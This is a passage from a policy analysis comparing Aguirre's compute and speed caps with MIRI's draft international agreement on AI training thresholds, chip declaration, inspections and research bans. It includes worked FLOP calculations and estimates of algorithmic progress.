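The first cap has two versions. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* describe it as a limit on training, whereas the chapter also counts the inference used to produce an output. Under the chapter's version, a model that took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train would have 10²⁶ FLOP left for any one answer, enough to run for less than 12 days at the maximum speed. A model trained with less compute could run for longer. The chapter's version therefore puts some limit on the trade between training and inference that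 Ord described.

### Why cap speed

Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, called for a limit on running speed months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. He argued that people can't meaningfully take part in a system that works far faster than they do, and compared this to running a company in which everyone else works at 100 times the chief executive's speed.

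Aguirre's second reason for limiting inference as well as training is that reasoning models do better when they use more computation to answer. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, he said that these long thinking times complicate matters only a little, because training and inference both take enough computation for governments to control.

The cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is very high for either purpose. In 2024, Aguirre estimated that a model needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to handle text at human speed, so the cap is at least 10,000 times his estimate. The gap is probably even larger, because his estimate relies partly on a leaked figure of 560 trillion FLOP per token for GPT-4. That figure is probably a thousand times too high, since by the 2 × N rule it would mean 280 trillion active parameters.

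Aguirre equates human thought with about seven tokens per second. The example model from earlier sections, with 100 billion parameters, needs 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s to run at that speed, so the cap on running speed would allow about 70 million copies. A model trained at the training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, with the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, would have about 1.3 trillion parameters, and the cap on running speed would allow more than five million copies. Real chips would run fewer copies because they operate below top speed.

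The cap would hardly slow a company that used a million times the usual computation on one problem, either. The example model would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which takes 20 seconds at the maximum rate. The cap would mainly stop a company from devoting several hundred thousand H100s to a single system.

### One system, not one company

In 2024, Aguirre wanted to limit inference on "a given neural network". The 2025 chapter applies the limit to an AI system made of "connected neural networks and other software". One table in the appendixes refers to any "model", but the definitions there fit a system better.

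Aguirre starts from a "compute causal graph", which is all the digital computations that could have changed a given output if their results had been different. The inference rate is the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. If several models contributed to an output, the computation by all of them counts.

Suppose a company uses 300,000 H100s to serve millions of customers whose conversations don't affect one another. Under the definition, each conversation is a separate series of outputs and falls far below the cap. The company could run any number of them, because the cap doesn't limit an operator's total. But Keep the Future Human also offers a shortcut that treats the rate as roughly the total speed of the cluster doing the inference. By that measure the company would be at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, three times the cap, so a regulator who relied on the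 shortcut would be limiting the size of the service.

The definition also covers copies that work together. Ten groups of copies, each running at 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, are within the cap if they work separately, but they count as one system at five times the cap if they use one another's results.

The cap on running speed would be hard to enforce. Aguirre suggests that governments could begin by limiting how many chips can communicate at high bandwidth. That limit suits training, but copies of a finished model can cooperate by sending short text messages over an ordinary connection, so groups in different data centres could together exceed the speed cap without breaking the limit on connections. He also suggests a minimum delay between computations once the work leading up to them passes a threshold, but someone would have to track all that work.

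Aguirre warned in 2024 that many highly capable systems running fast and in parallel would probably amount to a highly superhuman system, and that connecting networks might get around limits on each one. He argued that a system of connected networks would still be easier to manage than one giant network, provided its designers made the messages between its parts readable. With millions of copies, though, people could read only a tiny sample of the messages.

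### Counting a model's ancestors

For a fine-tuned model, Aguirre adds up the computation used for the original training, the fine-tuning and the data preparation. If a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He includes no exemption like the European Commission's one-third rule. If a developer used all 10²⁷ FLOP allowed on pre-training, nobody could legally fine-tune the model, even to fix a safety problem.

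A distilled model's training total also includes the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 100 billion parameters, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then turns it into a reasoning model by training it on a trillion tokens of a larger model's worked solutions. The larger model has a trillion parameters and took 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

| Computation | FLOP |
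|---|---|
| Pre-training the new model | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Training it on the worked solutions | 6 × 10²³ |
| Writing the solutions | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the teacher | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| Aguirre's total | About 8.1 × 10²⁶ |

The total is more than 120 times the computation used in the new model's own training, but still legal. If the model also learned from a second, unrelated teacher of the same size, the total would be about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the model would be illegal. A company that bought its training data from a rival might not know how much computation the teacher had used.

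Counting the teacher's compute closes a gap in the Commission's method, but a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would still allow many cycles of Ord's repeated distillation. Each computation appears only once in the graph, so a model that started at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and added 10²⁴ FLOP per cycle would stay under the cap for almost a thousand cycles.

Text from the web causes a different problem. Read literally, the rule would add a chatbot's entire training to the total of any model trained on one of its unedited answers. Answers from a few of the largest chatbots could put a small model over the cap. Under Aguirre's definition, the tracing stops where a person has "provided a significant change to the input", but most developers couldn't tell which pages people had edited. Aguirre doubts that anyone can know how much online content AI produces. A workable rule would need to ignore very small contributions,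 but he doesn't propose a cutoff.

His last rule exempts trials that people discard. If a company trains ten models at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, and its staff keep one and reject the rest, the model they keep counts as 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If software makes the choice, all ten appear to count, for a total of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the cap. This is because a different result from any of them could have changed which model the company kept. It is unclear whether an employee who picks the model with the highest test score is exercising human judgment. The company can also apply what it learned from the nine rejected models to its next run without counting their computation.

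### Whether the training cap would have stopped any run

Going by published figures, Aguirre's training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would not have stopped any run so far. In March 2025, he described that amount as more than anyone had used to train an AI system. It is 50 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The Epoch AI estimates that Ruiloba Portilla used in August 2026 were grouped into ranges that went no higher than 10²⁷ FLOP.

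But those estimates don't include the training of any teacher models, so some models may be closer to the cap under Aguirre's method. Developers also publish too little about their largest models for outsiders to be sure how close they are.

On the podcast, Aguirre said he would set the limit at today's level of computation or a little higher, so that systems could become somewhat but not radically more powerful. In Keep the Future Human, he concedes that unless a cap is quite low, it probably won't prevent AGI powerful enough to pose acute risks. He relies on liability and licensing to prevent such AGI.

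### From a US order to an international agency

The appendixes set out an example of how governments could introduce the caps:

1. The US government tells companies that are based in the US, do business there or use chips made there not to start training runs that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. It urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift its own pause if they refuse.
2. Within about a year, companies operating in the US have to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Chip makers add controls to their hardware, and whoever runs the hardware reports how much computation it performs.
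3. The US, China and other countries that make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members restrict chip exports to countries that stay out.
4. Chips report their use directly to the agency. Members agree on limits that become law in each country, and the agency can later lower them, or raise them if that is safe.

The opening pause applies only to training, and the example doesn't specify when the speed cap would begin. Members could adopt the cap in the fourth step, but until then companies could run existing models at any speed.

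The hardware controls would apply at a much lower level than the caps. A tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which by default would be the company that sold the chips. The 1,024 H100s that trained Olmo 3 reach about 1.01 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at top speed, so the Allen Institute would have needed this permission, even though its training run was too small to require registration.

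On the podcast, Aguirre compares the controls to Apple's ability to disable a stolen phone. A chip would repeatedly request permission to run and stop if it received none, so nobody would have to find an off switch in an emergency. He says chips such as the H100 already have the hardware needed for a first version, and that the governor could measure how much computation a chip performed without reading the data.

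### Licences and liability below the caps

Below the caps, the rules depend on how many of Aguirre's three properties a system has. Several tiers require a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

| System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
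| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limited risk, a permanent kill switch and alignment with human values, among other things |
| Above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

GPT-4 is strong only in generality, by Aguirre's examples. He lists OpenAI's o3 as strong in intelligence, and it is clearly general too. A system also counts as autonomous if someone could easily make it carry out long tasks without much supervision, so a reasoning model that works well in an agent harness is probably intelligent, general and autonomous. Its developer would then need approval before training it and would have to guarantee that it was controllable and aligned with human values before releasing it. Aguirre says nobody knows how to instil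 such values reliably. His licensing rules could therefore keep today's leading agents off the market, even though his caps would allow them.

Aguirre expects liability legislation to come faster than licensing. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm those systems caused, even if nobody could prove the developers were at fault. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, and a judge could halt dangerous training or use. Ordinary liability would still apply to AI that is weak, narrow or unable to do much without people, and to systems with a strong enough safety guarantee.

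Models well below the caps would also remain subject to ordinary liability. Aguirre would set the threshold for this at least ten times lower than the caps, so no higher than 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for inference. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with far less compute than this, so the developer of an agent based on it could probably avoid strict liability because of the model's size alone. The developer would still need a licence if the agent had all three properties.

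### A fixed cap and better methods

Aguirre accepts that better methods would weaken a fixed cap. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given result in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI systems improved that quickly, he writes, a limit on computation would not be useful for long. After three years at that rate, a model trained within a 10²⁷ FLOP cap could match one that would have needed about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the start. The speed cap would weaken too, since more efficient models could produce more output at the same rate of computation.

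Aguirre's first answer, like Yudkowsky's, is to lower the caps over time. On the podcast he added that efficiency gains probably have a limit, and he doubted that anyone could match GPT-4 with a thousandth of its computation. If he is right, powerful AI will still need enough chips for governments to track, but a training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP might not keep superintelligence out of reach. A thousandth of GPT-4's training computation is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of that cap.

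Faster hardware would make the controls more intrusive, because smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single chips, would be fast enough to need permission. Aguirre says that if computation stops being a useful measure, governments would need more detailed rules based on risk or ability. They would then have to define and test dangerous abilities, which he had hoped to avoid with hard numerical limits.

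## MIRI's draft agreement on training, post-training and existing models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a training limit a thousand times lower than Aguirre's, but would let people keep using all existing models. Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team published the full text of a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, the US and China would lead a coalition of states that halts progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which could take decades.

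Four of the fifteen articles determine most of what an AI company could still do with its models and chips. Article II defines the terms, Article IV limits training, Article V sets the rules for declaring chips, and Article VII provides for checks on how companies use those chips. An Executive Council, at first only the US and China, would make the political decisions. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring and could adjust the thresholds, subject to a veto by either country.

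### The limits on training

The agreement sets three thresholds: the Monitored Threshold (10²² FLOP), the Strict Post-training Threshold (10²³ FLOP) and the Strict Threshold (10²⁴ FLOP). The last column of the table extends Scher and colleagues' estimates for a cluster of 16 H100 chips, the largest an owner could keep undeclared.

| Computation in one run | Rule | Time for 16 H100s to reach the top of the band |
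|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed | 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 73 days |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring for pre-training; ban on post-training | 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | No upper limit |

To get approval, a developer has to hand over all its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the FLOP the run will use. Inspectors from both the US and China must be at the facility and approve the run in writing before it starts. If France joined the coalition, a French university that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP would need consent from both the US and China. The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist, and the technical body can ask for copies of the model during training.

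*Article IV*, a version of the training rules that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds but an easier procedure. Developers report to a single international agency and may go ahead if it hasn't responded after 30 days. The agency can extend that period any number of times, though governments can appeal against excessive delays.

The November agreement defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters. Scher and colleagues' examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and repeated self-play (the method behind AlphaGo Zero). The training thresholds don't apply to a better prompt or harness, because neither changes the parameters.

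MIRI's draft agreement counts operations either in the developer's number format or as the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever gives the higher total, so a company can't lower its count by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Miotti's treaty counts only 32-bit operations, which leaves room for a company to argue that switching to a smaller format lowers its count.

The ban would cover several models that were close to the best available in 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Nobody could legally train another model on that scale unless the technical body made an exception. Epoch AI estimates that the smaller gpt-oss-20b took 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the ban's threshold, but a new model trained on that scale would need approval. A training run at the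 threshold would cost around a million dollars.

Article II presumes that any unauthorised development that violates the training limits aims at superintelligence, so a company couldn't defend itself by saying that it only wanted a better chatbot.

### Why existing models stay in use

Miotti's treaty also bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would make people delete existing models above that line. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 such models in mid-2025. They think it isn't feasible to stop people from using them, because developers had already published the weights of many. They also don't believe today's AI is dangerous enough to justify giving up its benefits.

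MIRI thinks governments can prevent large modifications to existing models. Anyone can copy a file of weights, but retraining a big model takes many chips for weeks or months, and inspectors can monitor those chips. Without a limit on post-training, a company could take the strongest model available when the agreement began and keep improving it with reinforcement learning.

For this reason, any training of a model older than the agreement counts as post-training, whatever the developer calls it. Suppose a company has a base model that predates the agreement and took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and wants to continue pre-training it on new text with another 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The run would be illegal because it exceeds the 10²³ FLOP limit on post-training. If it counted as pre-training, the company could apply for approval.

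Oddly, the rule can limit small existing models more tightly than new ones. A model trained with 10²² FLOP before the agreement could receive at most 10²³ FLOP in any later run, while a company training a new model from scratch could apply to use up to 10²⁴ FLOP.

For DeepSeek-R1, the limit of 10²³ FLOP is about 2.5% of the compute used in the original training. At the earlier estimate of 4.7 × 10²² FLOP per million reinforcement learning problems, a company could legally train on about two million problems in one run. The limit would prevent post-training on the scale of pre-training, which Epoch AI expected leading companies to reach, but it would allow more than routine maintenance.

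The exemption covers every model that exists on the day the agreement takes effect, so the longer governments wait, the more capable the exempt models will be. A company that expected the agreement would have a reason to finish its largest training run before that day. If the agreement took effect halfway through the run, the unfinished model would presumably count as an existing one, and the company could add no more than 10²³ FLOP at a time.

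### Sixteen chips

The agreement doesn't limit how much inference a company may do. A company can serve any number of customers with an old model, or run the model for a month on one problem. But once it has more than 16 H100-equivalents in a cluster, it has to run inference on chips that inspectors can monitor.

An H100-equivalent is chip capacity equal to one Nvidia H100. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, have connections between machines that total more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on the same tasks over a network. Three servers with eight H100s each in the same building would be a cluster that the owner must declare. Two such servers would have exactly 16 chips, so the owner would not have to declare them. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

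The 16-chip limit fits the training thresholds because a legal, undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP, the size at which runs need approval, in 7.3 days. It would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which training a new model is forbidden. These times use Scher and colleagues' assumption that the owner trains with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and gets half of the chips' top speed, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in total. They call this realistic but optimistic.

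The post-training limit is easier to break with the same chips. At 50% of top speed, they could reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, and the weights of many models above the line are already free to download. Reinforcement learning would probably be slower, and at 10% of top speed the run would take a year. Even then, a group could break this limit in half the time it would need to break the limit on new models.

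Governments would have 120 days to locate all clusters above the limit and bring them into declared facilities. They would have to register the chips, update the register at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers do.

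Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and those with 10,000 to be relatively easy. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that governments probably can't monitor clusters of 16 chips reliably. Scher and colleagues would consider lowering the limit to eight, which would double the time an undeclared cluster needs for a forbidden run. However, governments would then have to find even smaller clusters.

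### Telling inference from training

Inspectors have to establish that nobody is using a declared facility's chips for forbidden training. Article VII lets them use tamper-proof cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. The operator may have to declare what each chip is doing, and the technical body can rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gets the same result. If none of this gives enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off.

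The technical body can also make training physically difficult. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model together need to exchange far more data than chips that only run one. If slow cables connect the chips, a company can still run a model to answer customers' questions but would struggle to train a large one.

Reinforcement learning is harder to detect, because much of the computation goes into generating attempts at tasks, which is inference. A company could generate the attempts on many loosely connected chips and update the weights on a small, fast cluster. Inspectors would have to find that cluster or notice that the attempts weren't going to customers.

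Article VII also allows limits on how fast chips run. Unlike Aguirre's speed cap, these limits would serve only to help inspectors detect forbidden work. If inspectors could confidently recognise inference, a company could run its existing models at full speed.

This permits a lot, because reasoning models gain so much from extra computation. Scher and colleagues accept it partly because controls on inference would be more invasive, and partly because they judged in August 2025 that running existing models couldn't do much to advance superintelligence. They mention OpenAI's reasoning models as an early sign that progress may come to depend less on large training runs. They think the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but might not be if governments delayed.

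### Cases the articles don't settle

A single run that added 9 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning to an old model would be illegal. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would each be below the post-training limit, and no article requires successive runs to be added together. MIRI's report elsewhere describes the limit as one on "total training FLOP", so MIRI may have intended a running total.

Each of the ten runs would need approval, and an inspector could refuse the tenth because of the previous nine. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. A hundred of those would add almost 10²⁴ FLOP to an old model, and a declared data centre with 1,600 H100s could complete them in about a week. Inspectors there would see the training and might argue that a hundred consecutive runs on the same weights are one "computational process", the definition's term, but the company could argue that they are separate. The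 European Commission and Aguirre both avoid this dispute by adding up the computation. The technical body could adopt the same rule without a new treaty, because it is allowed to propose changes to technical definitions.

Article IV bans any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP, but according to the draft's notes, this limit is meant for models that predate the agreement. If a company pre-trains a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and then uses 2 × 10²³ for reinforcement learning, its total is 7 × 10²³. The second run is illegal under the article's wording, but if the limit covers only older models, the company could apply for approval. The difference matters more as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training.

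The articles also don't mention inference that produces training data. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a task are part of the process that changes its parameters, so they should count as training. But when a company has one model write text and later trains another on it, writing the text changes no parameters and is probably not part of a training run.

In the earlier distillation example, MIRI's agreement would then count only the 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP for training the smaller model, so the company could apply for approval. If the agreement also counted the 10²⁴ FLOP for writing the text, it would ban the training outright.

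Inspectors can guard against this to some extent, because developers must show them the training data and use only whitelisted techniques. They could refuse a run that relied on an old model's best outputs, or the technical body could leave distillation off the whitelist. The treaty would therefore leave officials to decide whether a company may distil old models into new ones. Models trained with less than 10²² FLOP would be exempt from these checks.

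### Exceptions for medicine and self-driving cars

Under the November text, medical and self-driving systems are exempt only if the technical body authorises an exception. It may also authorise exceptions for safety evaluations and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. The US or China can veto any exception. The version that accompanies the book instead requires a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, so on a council of two, both members would have to vote for an exception rather than just not object to it.

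An exception can allow a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, so a carmaker might get permission to train a driving system with 3 × 10²⁴, or it can create a presumption that the technical body will approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. But American and Chinese inspectors must also approve each run in writing, and that rule contains no exception for medicine or cars. Read strictly, this rule would let either country block a run that the technical body was ready to approve.

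The draft is less clear about adapting an existing model. Suppose a hospital supplier wants to use 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train an old chatbot on medical cases. This exceeds the post-training limit but falls within the band where exceptions allow a presumption of approval. It would be strange if the supplier could get permission for a larger run from scratch but not for this one. But a retrained chatbot keeps all its general abilities and may gain some, while a new model trained only on X-rays can do little else, so the technical body would have good reason to treat the chatbot more strictly.

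The exception for safety evaluations would allow the fine-tuning that thorough testing requires. Most such tests would probably need far less than 10²³ FLOP, so the exception would matter mainly for very large tests.

### Why the line is so low

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute limits computation in its draft agreement because it can't measure AI abilities in advance, but it acknowledges that nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. It calls the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold a gamble that this isn't enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement begins. The 10²² FLOP threshold is also a gamble, because people could secretly discover better methods and use them in runs that nobody monitors.

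Forecasts from past results aren't reliable enough to set the first threshold. To use Kaplan and colleagues' relation between computation and loss, someone would have to work out what a given loss means for real abilities, such as designing a weapon or doing AI research. The relation also depends on methods and data staying the same. Forecasts might become more reliable if the agreement stopped progress in both.

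MIRI argues for caution in the face of this uncertainty, comparing the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right thing to do is brake hard. The argument depends on how likely and how bad the disaster would be. Someone who thought superintelligence was decades away under any method would see large, certain drawbacks and little benefit in a limit below today's models. MIRI thinks existing models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, and cites companies' admissions that they can't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological weapons.

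The 10²⁴ FLOP limit also allows for a delay before the agreement takes effect, which MIRI imagined would happen one or two years after publication. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP one year later would match a late-2025 model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One trained two years later would match a late-2025 model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice the computation used for DeepSeek-R1. A limit that looked strict in 2025 would therefore allow new models as good as that year's near-frontier models. MIRI adds that newer data suggest an even faster decline in the computation needed.

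MIRI considered other goals for the threshold in its draft agreement. Someone worried about job losses, for example, might want to prevent any model better than today's, since even small improvements could put people out of work. MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI. It hopes the dangerous level is above the best existing models, but recommends staying below those models because it doesn't know how far above them that level is.

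A higher compute limit would be easier to enforce, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10²⁴ on 1,000. MIRI gave this little weight, although it did set the lower threshold high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident.

### Objections and later versions

On the forum LessWrong, where MIRI also posted this reasoning, one commenter warned that politicians might find the proposal too extreme. The ban's threshold is a tenth of the computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The commenter thought lawmakers had chosen the higher thresholds for political reasons, and that their recent moves away from regulation might help the case for a stricter halt. One of the post's authors replied that the team had focused mainly on safety.

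The EU and California thresholds also only trigger duties and don't stop any training. Both are higher than MIRI's line, which is good evidence that MIRI's line would be hard to get through a parliament but does little to show that runs below 10²⁵ FLOP are safe.

A second commenter thought that MIRI had given enforcement too little weight. The commenter suggested that superintelligence might take only 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100, and argued that no government could prevent runs of that size, so people should look for a plan that doesn't depend on preventing them. Such a run would be a hundredth the size of the smallest one that MIRI would monitor. If the commenter's number is right, no threshold would work, and a halt would depend on keeping people from finding the method. MIRI's agreement does restrict research for that purpose, but the objection would apply to any halt that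 relies mainly on counting chips.

MIRI's *Summary*, an informal version from May 2026, keeps all three thresholds and the 16-chip limit. It gives safety and medicine as examples of exceptions but leaves out self-driving cars, probably for brevity, since it refers readers to the full report for details. It also omits the rule that any training of an older model counts as post-training, so someone who reads only the summary could think a company may continue an old model's pre-training up to 10²⁴ FLOP.

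The November report says that individuals rarely own 16 H100s, while MIRI's later summary acknowledges that a cluster of that size is comparable to the one at a well-funded university lab, so many academic groups would be close to having to declare their machines. By the summary's estimate, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4, and all of them would stay legal to run.

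Scher and colleagues published the report in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026. Its abstract still describes the proposal as technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence "if implemented today". At the threefold yearly rate that MIRI cites, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that month could match one that needed about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement first came out.

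## Bans on research into AI methods

MIRI's limits on training would weaken every year if researchers kept finding ways to train with less compute, so its draft agreement restricts research as well. PauseAI has suggested limits on publishing better algorithms. Article VIII of MIRI's draft would go further and ban research into them, and Article IX sets out how governments would check compliance.

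### What Article VIII restricts

Scher and colleagues restrict research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify. They list four kinds:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities or dramatically cut the computation it needs;
- ways to train a model on scattered machines outside monitored facilities, or to get around the FLOP thresholds;
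- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Nvidia could keep selling its existing chips, but its engineers would have to stop designing better ones. More efficient chips would make a secret data centre easier to hide because it would use less electricity. Stopping research on both chips and methods would remove much of the overhang that critics of the 2023 letter feared, although chips of existing designs would still accumulate.

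A Research Controls division would classify each restricted activity as either Controlled or Banned. Researchers could continue Controlled work, but their government would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Nobody could carry out, fund, supervise, teach or publish Banned work. The draft doesn't sort the four kinds into these classes, so a team with an idea for a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, would have to ask the division which class the work falls into.

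Research on specific applications would still be allowed if it doesn't advance general abilities. Scher and colleagues' examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

The words "significantly" and "dramatically" could exempt a lot of research. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) tested well-known changes to training one at a time on small models. Most of them cut the computation needed by less than half, which a researcher could plausibly call undramatic. Together, the changes, including a switch to a new architecture, cut it by a factor of about eight. The notes to Article VIII are stricter than its text and would cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train.

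The draft is also inconsistent about methods that improve a model's performance while it runs. According to the notes, the ban should include advances in the algorithms used for inference. But Article VIII lists only training methods, and the draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes techniques that leave the parameters unchanged, such as prompting. The notes would restrict research on better harnesses, such as the one that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, but a company could argue that the article and the definition allow it. The division could resolve the inconsistency by changing the definitions, unless the US or China vetoed the change.

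### Three arguments for a ban

Scher and colleagues first argue that steady progress in AI methods would shrink the clusters that inspectors have to watch. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, then after one year about five H100s could do what the draft's limit of 16 undeclared chips allowed at the start, and after three years a single chip would be more than enough. Eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that governments can respond to better methods by lowering the threshold for monitored clusters, but this doesn't help with clusters too small to monitor.

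Progress can also come in jumps. The standard example is the transformer, the 2017 architecture behind today's language models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues quote a factor of 60 from the same study. In their own experiments, they found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, was about 8-fold at a weak level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. The larger figure equals about three years of progress at threefold a year. Governments can plan to lower a threshold a little each year, but they might have no warning of a jump this large.

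The third argument concerns approaches other than deep learning, the method behind today's models. Scher and colleagues mention brain-inspired AI, genetic algorithms and older AI based on explicit rules. They expect these approaches to need far less computation, in which case limits on chips would hardly affect them. This is the most speculative of the three arguments, because the draft gives no evidence that any of these approaches is close to working. According to the notes, people learn from much less data than AI models need. That is a good reason to think more data-efficient methods exist, but they might still need a lot of computation.

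### How fast methods are improving

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 6.3.

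*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of ability. This let the team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, compare old and new models that had never taken the same test. They found faster progress than the 2024 study did, but their results were broadly consistent with it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 figure of about sixfold a year for modern models, but conservatively uses threefold in its own projection.

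MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher rates for models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, the author identified the models that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model, then fitted a line to estimate how fast the requirement fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average that weighted the levels by the author's judgement was about 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

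The estimates differ partly because the 2024 study covers only pre-training, whereas MIRI's figures include post-training, which improved greatly after 2023. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists two other estimates for the entire training process, of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year.

MIRI also measures catch-up, or how quickly developers find cheaper ways to match what an earlier model could do. *GATE* (2025), a paper on an economic model of AI automation, notes that catch-up may be faster than extending what the best models can do. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is possible and can often train on the earlier model's outputs.

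Some of the catch-up may not be real savings, because developers may tune newer models to do well on popular tests, and reasoning models move part of the computation from training to inference.

Measured efficiency gains also depend on which models are used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models. The series appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays twofold throughout, which means no yearly progress.

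The table applies four of these rates to MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Yearly improvement | What a 10²⁴ FLOP run could match after two years | Cap needed to hold ability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| 16-fold | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

At the 16-fold rate, the cap would have to fall below 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to require permission. At the 60-fold rate, the cap would have to be so low that one H100 could reach it in just over three days, assuming the chip speed that Scher and colleagues use.

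The two lower rows need careful reading because a catch-up rate can't show that a small training run would surpass the best existing model. The catch-up rate is the right one to use if the aim is to keep an existing ability, such as help with biological weapons, out of more people's hands. For preventing superintelligence, the slower rate at which methods extend the best models' abilities matters more. All these rates come from years when thousands of people were free to do the research that Article VIII would restrict.

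### Whether a cap on computation would slow research anyway

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a limit on computation might slow research without a separate ban. To examine this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used by the developers of two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated the total computation in the original experiments and the speed of the hardware. A quarter of the innovations took negligible computation because they were faster ways to do the same calculation.

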